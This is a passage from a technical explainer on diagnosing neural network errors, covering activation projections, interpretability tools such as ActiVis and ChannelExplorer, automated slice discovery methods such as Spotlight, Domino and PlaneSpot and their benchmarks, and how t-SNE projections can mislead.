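The best layer can also depend on the class. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) compared AlexNet with the deeper GoogLeNet on ImageNet. GoogLeNet was less accurate than AlexNet on a few classes of simple objects, such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar". Classifying these images from GoogLeNet's intermediate activations was more accurate than using its output. For such a class, someone who looked only at a projection of the last hidden layer might wrongly conclude that the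 network never had the features it needed.

A change between two layers still doesn't identify the faulty one. If a misclassified cat lies apart from the dogs in one layer and among them in the next, the later layer may have discarded a useful difference. Or the earlier layer may have separated the cat by something irrelevant, such as its background, which the later layer correctly discarded. To decide between these explanations, the designer needs to know which neurons changed.

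### Which neurons differ?

A projection reduces the difference between two activation vectors to a distance, which doesn't show how many neurons contribute to it. Two inputs are 5 apart if their activations differ by 5 in only one neuron, or by 0.5 in each of 100 neurons. In the first case, one feature separates them, and the designer can look for inputs that activate that neuron strongly. In the second, there may be no single feature to find. Colouring a projection by one neuron's output, as with neuron 460, shows only that neuron.

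Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), in *ACTIVIS*, describe a tool, ActiVis, that places a table of neurons beside the projection. It works like the heatmap of class averages, but a row can also stand for a single input or for any group of inputs, such as all questions that contain the word "where". Here is an invented example for questions that a network sorts by the kind of answer they ask for:

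| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number questions, classified correctly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Number questions, classified as descriptions | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Description questions, classified correctly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The misclassified number questions differ from the correct ones in neurons 1 and 2, where they closely resemble description questions. The two groups do not differ in neuron 3. The next step would be to read the questions that activate neuron 2 most strongly. In ActiVis, the designer can also sort the neurons by their average output for one class and point at a row to highlight its members in the projection.

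Kahng and colleagues illustrate the tool with a fictional user, Susan, whose network sorts questions into six categories. The rows for the categories look distinct in the table, but the categories overlap in the projection. Susan sees that the network has misclassified many questions that ask for a number. She compares two of these with two correctly classified ones and finds very different activation patterns. Many of the misclassified questions begin with "What is", which is typical of questions that ask for a description but also occurs in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She then adds a row for all questions beginning with "What is", sees no clear pattern in it, and trains new models that take longer sequences of words into account.

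The hypothesis is plausible, but Susan's evidence for it is weak. Four questions are too few to establish a pattern, and a row that averages number questions with description questions could look blurred even if the network handled both perfectly. She would learn more from separate rows for each category and for correct and wrong predictions, and from counting how many of the correctly classified number questions begin with "What is". The scenario ends before the new models produce any results.

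Kahng and colleagues' case studies involved three Facebook engineers and data scientists, whom they call Bob, Dave and Carol. Each spent an hour with the researchers examining text classifiers from their own work. Bob and Dave liked being able to check sentences they had collected as test cases, such as "Let's take a cab", which a model for detecting transport requests should recognise. Bob also noticed that some words he expected to produce strong activations did not.

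Carol found that some texts with very different content had unexpectedly similar activations, and that some neurons didn't respond at all. She decided to change some of the training parameters. These sessions show that practitioners could form hypotheses with the tool. Kahng and colleagues do not report whether Carol's changes improved the model. They describe improved models in a further scenario about ranking content, but that scenario is based on discussions with Facebook staff rather than an experiment.

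The history of ActiVis also explains why it combines a table with a projection. It had no projection at first, and one researcher wanted more detail than each neuron's average. Kahng and colleagues tried adding the variance and distribution of each neuron's outputs, but other researchers warned that these summaries could mislead too, because they describe neurons one at a time and can miss patterns across several of them. Kahng and colleagues therefore added the projection, which shows whether a group of inputs clusters together, while the table shows which neurons are responsible.

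### Errors within and between groups of classes

With 1,000 classes, a projection is hard to read, and so is a table with one row per class. Alsallakh and colleagues started from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each class's images each possible label. When they put similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the errors on ImageNet fell into two blocks, one for natural objects, such as animals and plants, and one for artefacts, such as vehicles and devices. If errors were random and the blocks equally large, about half would fall inside them. Each block contained smaller blocks, so the confusions followed a hierarchy of classes.

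Alsallakh and colleagues found the same hierarchy when they trained a simple classifier on the activations of individual layers. Early layers could separate broad groups of classes nearly as well as the output layer, but telling apart similar classes, such as breeds of dog, required deeper layers. AlexNet also learned the broad groups first during training. It could distinguish the main ones after one pass through the training images and learned the finer distinctions later.

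A designer can use the hierarchy to sort errors before investigating them. When a classifier confuses two breeds of dog, the error is within a narrow group, and the cause is probably in the later layers or the images. Errors outside the blocks are more surprising. Some of these errors came from the labels, since ImageNet has separate classes for "missile" and "projectile, missile", and for monitors and desktop computers. Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that such problems affect about 5% of the classes.

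They also tested whether the hierarchy could improve a network. During training, they added outputs to the early layers of AlexNet and trained these to recognise broad groups of classes, with three groups at the first layer and more at later ones. They removed these outputs after training. The error rate fell from 42.6% to 34.33%, and the share of images whose correct class was not among the network's top five guesses fell from 19.6% to 13.02%.

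Alsallakh and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the hierarchy, but some of it could come from adding the extra outputs. Training with these outputs adjusts the early layers' weights more directly, which could help even if the groups of classes made no sense. Training a second network with random groups would separate the two effects.

Their most useful example for diagnosis starts with the four neurons in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet that were most relevant to strawberries. One responded to red objects, one to dotted objects, one to objects with bumps and one to roughly triangular natural objects. Unripe strawberries and strawberries in black-and-white photographs did not activate the neuron for red, and the network often misclassified them. This suggests that the network relies on colour.

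Alsallakh and colleagues then tested the role of colour directly by converting the ImageNet validation images to greyscale. They reported that performance fell by 60% for fruit but by only 3% for wheeled vehicles, whose colours vary widely in the training images. Lifeboats were an exception among the artefacts, with a fall of 84%, because those in the training images had a particular colour. They propose adding greyscale images or examples in other colours for the affected classes. This diagnosis is stronger than a projection alone can give because it connects a neuron to a visible feature and then changes only that feature.

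### Tracing confusion to layers and channels

*ChannelExplorer* describes a tool for tracing confusion between classes through a network's layers and then into its channels, the grids of numbers that its filters produce. The tool reduces each channel to one number, the strength of its response, and draws a projection for each layer the designer opens.

Because a projection can distort distances, the tool also compares images directly. For each image $i$, it takes the set $S_i$ of the most strongly responding channels in a layer and calculates the Jaccard similarity of two images:

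$$J_{ij} = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

If each set contains 100 channels and the images have 50 in common, there are 150 different channels and the similarity is 1/3. High similarity between images of two classes suggests that the layer barely distinguishes the classes, while low similarity within a class suggests that the class contains several kinds of images. A third view, a heatmap, has a row for each channel and a column for each image. A channel that responds to all the tiger sharks and to nothing else appears as a stripe across the tiger-shark columns.

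In one of the tool's case studies, tigers mislabelled as "tiger cat" formed a consistent group only in the network's last few convolutional blocks, mixed8 to mixed10. A designer who had projected only earlier layers could have missed this group.

In another case, the projection divided oxen into musk oxen and bulls, and bison into those in hot and those in cold surroundings. The researchers gave each subgroup its own label and retrained the final layer for 1,002 classes instead of 1,000. Accuracy stayed the same. The network can therefore distinguish these subgroups, but there is no sign that putting them under one label had caused errors.

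Projections have also been applied to networks other than classifiers. In one that judges whether sharpened photographs look real, coral reefs shared channels with cliffs, and orangutans with Persian cats, probably because of their textures. Shared channels therefore don't always reflect a shared subject. In the image generator Stable Diffusion, the projection separated natural scenes from urban ones, but some neighbouring points had nothing meaningful in common.

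The channels at the bottom of the heatmap seem to contribute little, and some of them responded to the borders or corners of every image. The researchers removed up to 74% of one layer's channels, starting with those least useful for separating the classes, and the network's score on 50,000 images changed only from 0.500 to 0.498. This is good evidence that the layer had far more channels than it needed for this task.

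For the evaluation, nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning each used the tool for an hour on 25 images from five classes. All nine agreed that white sharks and tiger sharks were the most easily confused pair. Five chose Persian cats as the class that varied most internally, and four chose white sharks.

The students also followed a confusing image back through the network to find where the confusion became less noticeable. Their choices ranged from the block mixed6 to mixed10, and nobody chose mixed8. The 2025 version of *ChannelExplorer* describes these answers as widely varied and concludes that the tool can't locate a faulty layer exactly. The 2026 version describes them as a similar range of layers and evidence of stable reasoning. The range covers much of the later part of the network, so the 2025 description seems fairer. The students suggested that retraining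 the layers they had picked might help, but neither version reports that anyone tried it.

In the final task, the students had to find channels that respond misleadingly. All of them picked channels from the bottom half of the heatmap, and removing these left the network's performance unchanged. *ChannelExplorer* reports this as a success, but the researchers had already found that they could remove most of the layer's channels with almost no loss in performance. If the chosen channels had been misleading the network, accuracy should have improved without them.

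## Can the search for groups of errors be automated?

A designer who searches a projection by eye can examine only a few regions and has to notice what the images there have in common. Slice discovery automates part of this work. A slice is a group of inputs that share a trait, and a slice discovery method looks for slices on which a network performs poorly. Most methods represent each input by a vector, often its activations in the last hidden layer. They group the inputs by the positions of their vectors and by the network's errors, then rank the groups by how serious the errors are. A person or a second model then describes what the members of each group share.

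The search is simpler if the data come with recorded properties, such as age or place of birth. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, describes an early method called Slice Finder, which tries combinations of such properties and uses statistical tests to find those on which a model performs poorly. Photographs usually have no such records, so methods for images use embeddings, which are lists of numbers such as the classifier's activations or similar values from another network.

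*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires that the network perform badly on a slice and that people be able to name what the slice's members share. The first requirement is trivial to meet on its own, since the set of all misclassified inputs has an error rate of 100%. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would wrongly suggest that the network always fails on such photographs.

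### Moving a spotlight towards high loss

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search activation space for one region at a time. Their spotlight has a centre $\mu$ and a precision $\tau$, which sets how narrow it is. Each input gets a weight that is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 with distance:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation vector of input $i$. An algorithm then moves and resizes the spotlight to maximise the weighted average of the losses $\ell_i$:

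$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\; \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i k_i \geq S$$

The condition on $S$ stops the spotlight from shrinking onto the single worst input. Suppose six inputs lie on a line, three at 1, 2 and 3 with losses of 2, 3 and 2, and three at 9, 10 and 11 with losses of 0.1, 4 and 0.1. Let $S = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A spotlight centred at 2 gives the first three inputs weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so their weighted average loss is $(1 + 3 + 1)/2 = 2.5$. A spotlight centred at 10 gives the other three the same weights, and their average is $(0.05 + 4 + 0.05)/2 = 2.05$. The first position is better, even though the input with the highest loss is at 10.

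To find another region, the algorithm reduces each input's loss in proportion to its weight and starts again. In the example, the losses at 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 0 and 1, so the next spotlight covers the inputs around 10.

d'Eon and colleagues tried values of $S$ from 0.1% to 10% of the data and found that small spotlights were too selective to show a pattern, while large ones included too much. They chose 2% for images and 5% for other data as a compromise.

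On a network that predicts the perceived gender of a face, five successive spotlights found faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method had no access to labels for age or race. D'Eon and colleagues used those labels afterwards to confirm the demographic differences. On a network that judges whether product reviews are positive, the first spotlight found reviews in Spanish. The network had been trained only on English and consistently classified them as negative.

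Listing the inputs with the highest loss was much less useful. For the reviews, almost all the listed inputs had wrong labels, such as a four- or five-star rating on a review that calls the product a waste of money. d'Eon and colleagues report more ambiguous results for chest X-rays and for questions about a text. In all these cases, they looked at the contents of the groups and then named them themselves, so the results don't show how many weak groups the spotlight missed.

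### Grouping by embedding, label and prediction

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, divides all the inputs into slices at once. By default it doesn't use the classifier's own activations. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, which gives images and text embeddings in the same space. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as if each input came from one of $K$ slices, by maximising

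$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $P(S_j)$ is the share of inputs in slice $j$, $z_i$ is the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's prediction. Each slice has a bell curve for its embeddings, a table of label frequencies and a table of prediction frequencies. The fitting algorithm alternates between assigning inputs to slices and updating the curves and tables.

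The exponent $\gamma$ sets the weight of the labels and predictions relative to the embedding. Suppose the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, and the cat's embedding fits two slices of cats equally well. The network misclassifies 90% of the cats in the first slice as dogs, but only 10% in the second. With $\gamma = 1$, the cat is nine times as likely to belong to the first slice as to the second. With $\gamma = 10$, it is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, times as likely. A factor this large can be reasonable because the densities of two bell curves in a space with many dimensions can differ by as much. If $\gamma$ is 0, the method ignores errors, and if it is extremely large, the method does little more than sort inputs by label and prediction.

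To describe a slice, Domino takes the slice's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a slice of cats photographed outdoors, this should remove what is typical of cats and leave what is typical of the outdoors. Domino then searches several thousand phrases for the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with this difference. In tests with known slices in natural images, the correct name or a synonym ranked first in 35% to 41% of cases and in the top ten in 49% to 57%, depending on the kind of slice.

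### Clustering a projection

PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, is the closest to what a designer does with a projection. It handles one class at a time, in these steps:

1. Take the last hidden layer's activation vectors for all images of the class.
2. Project them onto a plane with scvis, a method that combines the aims of t-SNE and an autoencoder, and rescale both coordinates to run from 0 to 1.
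3. Add a third coordinate, $w \cdot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the network's confidence in the correct class and $w$ is a weight.
4. Fit a mixture of bell curves to the resulting points $(s_{i1}, s_{i2}, w h_i)$. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, decides the number of clusters.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Here are seven invented images of trucks, classified by a network that only distinguishes trucks from cars, so confidence in "truck" below 0.5 means an error. The weight is 0.5 to make the numbers easy to follow.

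| Image | Position on the plane | Confidence in "truck" | Third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| B | (0.14, 0.20) | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| C | (0.80, 0.70) | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| D | (0.84, 0.70) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| E | (0.80, 0.74) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| F | (0.84, 0.74) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| G | (0.82, 0.72) | 0.06 | 0.03 |

On the plane, C to G form one group. C and E are 0.04 apart there, but 0.42 apart when the confidence is included as a third coordinate. Seven points are too few to fit a mixture reliably, but the distances suggest three clusters: A and B, C and D, and E to G. The last has an error rate of 1 and three errors, so it scores $1 \times 3 = 3$, while the others score 0. Without the confidence, the cluster of C to G would score $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$.

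The ranking favours clusters with many errors over those with a high error rate. A cluster with 10 errors among 20 images scores 5, while a cluster of four images, all misclassified, scores 4.

Plumb and colleagues used a much smaller weight, 0.025. The third coordinates of C and E would then differ by only 0.021, but the mixture can still separate them because a bell curve can be narrow in one direction and wide in the others.

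### Tests with planted groups

Nobody has a complete list of the groups an ordinary network handles badly, so researchers plant some and check which ones a method recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they made a subclass rare in training, linked a class to an irrelevant property, or gave part of a class wrong labels. Their measure, precision-at-10, is the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group that belong to the planted group. By their criterion for success, their method, Domino, identified the planted group in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

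Plumb and colleagues made a stricter test, SpotCheck, from simple synthetic images in which a network has to detect a square. The images vary in six to eight features, such as the colour of the square or the presence of a circle, and the images in a planted group share a combination of five to seven feature values. During training, every image in a planted group has the wrong label. The trained network fails on nearly all images inside the planted groups and almost none outside, so every group a method reports can be scored.

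A planted group counts as found if two conditions hold. At least 80% of the images in a returned group must come from the planted group, and the returned groups that pass this test must together contain at least 80% of the planted group. Suppose a planted group has 100 images, and a method returns one group of 50 images, 45 of them (90%) from the planted group, and another of 40 images, 38 of them (95%) from the planted group. Both returned groups pass the first test, and together they contain 83 of the 100 planted images, so the planted group counts as found. If the method had returned only the first group, the planted group would not count as found, because only 45 of its 100 images would be covered.

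Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on 100 such networks. They then planted groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Planted groups found, synthetic images | Returned groups that are false, synthetic images | Planted groups found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow (a decision tree on another network's activations) | 43% | 3% | 9% |
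| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method missed about half the groups in real photographs, despite the easier thresholds. The share of false groups is unknown for COCO, because the COCO networks may have weak groups besides the planted ones.

On 50 further synthetic networks, PlaneSpot found 85% of the groups when it projected the activations to two dimensions, 86% with four, 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. Reducing the activations to a plane therefore lost almost nothing, while keeping more than four dimensions made the results worse, possibly because clusters are harder to fit in a larger space. The kind of projection also mattered. In two dimensions, t-SNE did as well as scvis, but PCA found only 70%. On COCO, scvis and t-SNE both found 48% and PCA 33%.

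This is good evidence that a plane can preserve the groups a designer looks for, but PlaneSpot also needed the classifier's confidence. On the 20 networks used for tuning, it found 57% of the groups from position alone and 95% when it also used confidence. A designer can see both by colouring the points by confidence.

The way Plumb and colleagues planted the groups also makes them easier to find. Because the network learned to answer "no square" for these images, its last hidden layer had to represent them differently from other images with squares. Natural weak groups may be less distinct. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open question, and tried other ways of planting groups. When they assigned wrong labels at random, the network learned all the intended weaknesses in 36 of 50 trials with half the labels wrong, and in 5 of 50 with 30% wrong. Leaving the groups out of training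 never produced the weaknesses, because the network still recognised the squares.

### Merged, narrow and missing groups

All four methods found a smaller share of the planted groups when a network had three than when it had one. On the synthetic images, every method except Spotlight also had more trouble finding more specific groups. A real network may well have many groups it does poorly on, some of them very specific, so tests with a single planted group probably overstate how well the methods work.

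Plumb and colleagues examined which clusters contained the images of the missed groups. For PlaneSpot, 57% of these images were in clusters that merged several planted groups, and 42% were in clusters with too many images from outside any planted group. A merged cluster is a serious problem for diagnosis because its errors have several causes, so the designer may find no common trait or may settle on one that explains only some of the errors.

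The projection usually separated the groups even when the clustering merged them. Plumb and colleagues looked at the ten networks with the most merging and could easily tell the planted groups apart by eye in eight of the projections. They knew which groups to look for, but the result suggests that a person can correct the clusters. A designer could let the method rank the clusters and then redraw their boundaries in the projection.

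A returned group can also be too narrow. In one of Domino's published examples, the planted group was people wearing glasses, but the method returned men wearing glasses. A designer could wrongly conclude that gender caused the errors. Comparing the error rates of men and women with glasses would reveal the mistake.

Plumb and colleagues also looked for weak groups that earlier studies had found, using projections of activations from networks trained on real photographs. They could see most of the groups, but photographs of tiger cats without a close-up of the face did not stand out. Photographs of frisbees without dogs or people appeared as scattered outliers, which a clustering algorithm would probably miss.

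In one case the projection led Plumb and colleagues to correct an earlier finding that a network had trouble with tench, a kind of fish, when nobody was holding it. In the projection, the network did as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, and the weak group was tench under water. They then collected 40 new photographs of each kind. The network correctly classified 40 of the held fish, 39 of those in nets and 35 of those under water. The difference is small, but the test is sound because they chose the photographs without regard to the network's performance.

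### The choice of embedding

Two inputs can be neighbours in one embedding and far apart in another, so the embedding limits which groups a method can find. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's mixture model and changed only the embedding. For networks trained on photographs, CLIP embeddings gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own activations did. BiT, which Sohoni and colleagues also tried, did as well as CLIP, so the gain in this comparison did not come from CLIP's training on captions.

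The result was the opposite on the synthetic squares, where the share of planted groups that Domino found rose from 64% to 80% when Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the classifier's activations. CLIP learned from photographs on the web, which look nothing like coloured shapes on a plain background.

CLIP's advantage also depended on the cause of the errors, and was much smaller when a classifier relied on an irrelevant property that accompanied the class. Such a classifier has to represent that property to use it, so its own activations tend to separate the images by it, as they largely did for the chest drains. For rare subclasses and wrong labels, the classifier may barely represent the shared trait, and an outside model may represent it better. However, an outside model can also group images by a trait that has no effect on the classifier.

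On rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, Domino's mixture model had about twice the precision of GEORGE, Sohoni and colleagues' method of clustering within each class, when both used the same embeddings. But where a class was correlated with an irrelevant property, simply sorting the inputs by label and prediction did better than Domino. This sorting is worth trying first because it needs neither an embedding nor tuning.

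### Clustering by influence on the loss

Position in activation space is only indirect evidence that two errors have the same cause. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, propose a more direct criterion. They group test inputs whose losses depend on the same training examples in the same way. To estimate how training example $z'$ affects the loss $L$ on test input $z$, they use

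$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on $z$ changes with each of the network's parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss. A negative value means that the loss on $z$ would probably fall if the designer removed $z'$ and trained the network again.

A list of such values for every training example would be very long. Wang and colleagues therefore compute a vector for each input, usually of 100 numbers, which they call the influence embedding. The product of two of these vectors approximates the influence of one input on the other. They then apply k-means to the embeddings of the test inputs.

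For the output layer alone, and leaving out $H$, the similarity of two inputs becomes

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \; x^{\top}x'$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are their activation vectors in the last hidden layer, $p$ and $p'$ are the network's output probabilities, and $y$ and $y'$ have a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for the others. Suppose several images have the same activation vector, with $x^{\top}x' = 1$. A truck that the network calls a car with 90% probability has $y - p = (0.9, -0.9)$. Its similarity to another truck with the same error is 1.62. Its similarity to a truck that the network correctly classifies with 90% probability would be 0.18, and to a car that it calls a truck with 90% probability −1.62. Images with exactly the same activations can't get such different outputs, but images with similar activations can, and the formula then separates them. It thus combines position and error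 without a weight like $\gamma$ or $w$ to tune.

The method can also point to a cause in the training data. For each slice, Wang and colleagues list the most harmful training examples, which they call its opponents. One slice from a network trained on ImageNet contained both vine snakes and analog clocks. Its opponents all showed a clock hand, which looks like a thin snake. A projection that groups images by overall similarity might never place the snakes and clocks near each other.

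In another test, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to all the training X-rays of one age group but not to the test X-rays. The worst slice consisted of test X-rays from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents had the added mark. The method therefore found the weak group, but the test does not show that it identified the mark as the cause. Every training X-ray from that age group had the mark, so the opponents could have been harmful for some other reason related to age.

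Wang and colleagues report that their method had higher precision than Domino on nearly all the test cases of Eyuboglu and colleagues, for example 65% compared with 40% for rare subclasses in photographs. On part of SpotCheck, their method found 91% of the planted groups and PlaneSpot found 85%, but the 91% has an uncertainty of 9 points, so the difference could be chance. More of the groups their method returned were false, 15% compared with 7% for PlaneSpot. Their method is also harder to apply, because it needs the training data and the network's parameters as well as its activations.

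### Tags and concepts

Recent methods often describe the images before grouping them. They use a model for images and text to tag each image, for example as "night" or "snow", and then look for combinations of tags with many errors. *HiBug2* (2025) contrasts these methods with ones that form groups first and then describe them. Tagging first gives each group a name from the start, but the tags can be wrong, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 yes-or-no tags, there are 9,120 ways to choose three tags and a value for each, so some combinations will have many errors by chance.

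LADDER, another recent method, retrieves sentences that mention attributes connected with the errors, then collects the images that lack these attributes, as *CASPER* describes it. In the collapsed lung example, a retrieved sentence might mention a chest drain, and the candidate slice would be the X-rays without one.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use a network that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from these concepts alone. CB-SLICE selects the concepts that most affect the output for misclassified inputs and clusters the errors by the network's scores for them. Konforti and colleagues compared it with older methods on four data sets with known weak groups. These are the precision-at-10 values when all the methods analysed the same networks:

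| Data set | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 72% | 22% | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| CelebA | 92% | 63% | 49% | 55% | 0% | 17% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 82% | 70% | 83% | 60% | 20% | 21% |
| MNIST-Sum (the sum of two digits) | 95% | 44% | 17% | 50% | 5% | 5% |

Spotlight found 79% of the groups on the synthetic squares but almost nothing here, which shows how much these rankings depend on the benchmark. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. They did not include PlaneSpot or influence embeddings in their comparison.

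The ten most typical members of a slice can also misrepresent the whole. On Waterbirds, 72% of Domino's top ten came from the planted group, but only 17% of the whole matching slice did, so a designer who looked at those ten images and treated the entire slice as one problem would be mostly wrong. For CB-SLICE, 70% of the whole matching slice came from the planted group.

Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified inputs, which excludes most of the images that dilute the other methods' slices. Its concepts also already included the properties that defined the planted groups, such as the background of the birds. A designer who doesn't know what is wrong may not have the right concept available.

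CB-SLICE is most useful for separating two kinds of cause. In one MNIST-Sum slice, the network read a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. More varied 3s in training might help. In another slice, the network recognised both 1s but still gave the wrong sum. Most pairs of 1s in training were red, and these were not, so the network needed more examples of pairs that weren't red.

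*GH-ESD* (2025) explains why comparisons of this kind usually report precision rather than the share of weak groups found. Groups can be described at different levels of detail, so a method may split one known group or merge two and still be right. The number of groups found therefore depends on the rules for matching them to the known groups.

### Groups of errors in language models

Language models' errors can also form groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) mention that GPT-5 placed Montreal further north than London and said that going from Ulaanbaatar to Paris means going south. Both errors could come from treating cold places as northern. A person can quickly judge whether two such errors belong together, so Zhang and colleagues ask for a few such judgments and train a small classifier to extend them to the rest of the data.

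They tested this on online comments with the activations of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. The classifier requests judgments on the comments it classifies with the least confidence. For a slice of comments that readers had marked with "disagree", it was 85.8% accurate after 250 judgments, 2% of those available. Slices about a particular identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were easier to recognise, probably because their comments share certain words.

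Zhang and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. With a simple linear classifier, this raised the best accuracy on the "disagree" slice from 81.0% to 83.0% and reduced the judgments needed from 3,500 to 1,000. With a small neural network, the original activations gave better results. The test measured only how well the classifiers recognise slices that people had already defined. It didn't show that the method can discover a new slice, or that the language model makes more errors on these comments.

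Other work groups a language model's errors without using its activations. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to expose errors, then clusters those errors. Across models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (correlation 0.864), which the paper takes as a sign that weaker models fail in more ways. But a clustering algorithm could also produce more clusters because it has more errors to group. Comparing the models on equal numbers of errors would show how much of the correlation remains.

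*TRUE* (2026) groups errors by a model's written reasoning. A language model compares each wrong solution with a correct one, describes the step where they diverge, and merges similar descriptions into a short list of failure modes. The method then adds a suspected difficulty to problems the model had solved, removes or simplifies it in problems the model had failed, and measures how often the new answers are right. This is equivalent to painting over the dark border beside a digit.

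## When does a projection mislead the designer?

A projection misleads a designer when neighbours on the plane are not neighbours in activation space, or when the designer relies on a property the method doesn't preserve, such as the size of a group. Some wrong neighbours are unavoidable, because a vector in a space of many dimensions can be the nearest neighbour of hundreds of others, while a point on a plane can be the nearest neighbour of at most six. If two of those others lay less than 60 degrees apart as seen from the point, the farther one would be closer to the nearer one than to the point itself.

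In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) cite their more general result that any method that draws data in a small, fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all data sets.

### Wrong neighbours and wrong diagnoses

False neighbours and missing neighbours can both lead to a wrong diagnosis. False neighbours are points that lie close together on the plane although their activation vectors are far apart. Missing neighbours are inputs with similar vectors whose points lie far apart.

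Suppose the activation vector of a 3 lies among those of other 3s, but t-SNE draws its point among the 5s. The 5s are then false neighbours, the other 3s are missing neighbours, and the point looks like an outlier only because of the projection. A designer who selects the point will compare it with the wrong images, and may well find some resemblance to a 5. Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that the visual outliers in their projections may or may not appear, depending on how t-SNE is initialized.

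A projection can also place neighbouring activations far apart (missing neighbours), which can create a false split. For example, t-SNE can divide a continuous range of images into two clusters. A designer could then spend weeks trying to remove a difference between two groups that don't exist in the activations.

A hidden error group is harder to notice because nothing in the projection looks wrong. Suppose 18 errors have very similar activation vectors, but the projection draws them in three places, each with 6 errors among 100 points. If the network's overall error rate is 6%, none of these places stands out. False neighbours can also hide the group by surrounding the errors with correctly classified inputs that aren't close to them in activation space.

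### Starting positions and perplexity

The random start of t-SNE and changes in the data make the positions of whole groups especially unstable. Rauber and colleagues note that even small changes often move groups a long way, and that aligning the drawings afterwards can't undo this. *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Machado dos Reis, 2026) reproduces t-SNE drawings of between 2,000 and 100,000 MNIST digits. The groups of digits stay well separated, but they change places wildly from one drawing to the next. A designer who sees the 3s next to the 8s therefore shouldn't conclude that the network represents 3s as more like 8s than like 5s.

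Perplexity, the effective number of neighbours, affects small groups most. Suppose 20 misclassified inputs form a tight group and the designer sets the perplexity to 40. Each input has only 19 others in its group, so the group alone can give a perplexity of at most 19. The algorithm therefore widens the bell curve until vectors outside the group get some weight, and these pull the group towards its surroundings. At a perplexity of 5, each input has strong ties to only a few others, so a large group without subclasses can break into clumps.

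Other settings also matter. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) warns that UMAP plots easily mislead people who don't understand the method. He later updated his demonstration, partly to make sure the software treated its input as distances.

### Gaps that look wider than they are

The empty space between two groups on a t-SNE plot says little about how far apart they are. Bergam and colleagues trace this to a simple property of the formula for similarities. Suppose we add the same constant $C$ to the squared distance between every pair of vectors. Writing $d_{ij}$ for the original distance, the new similarity is

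$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

The constant cancels, so t-SNE has exactly the same similarities to work with and can produce exactly the same drawing.

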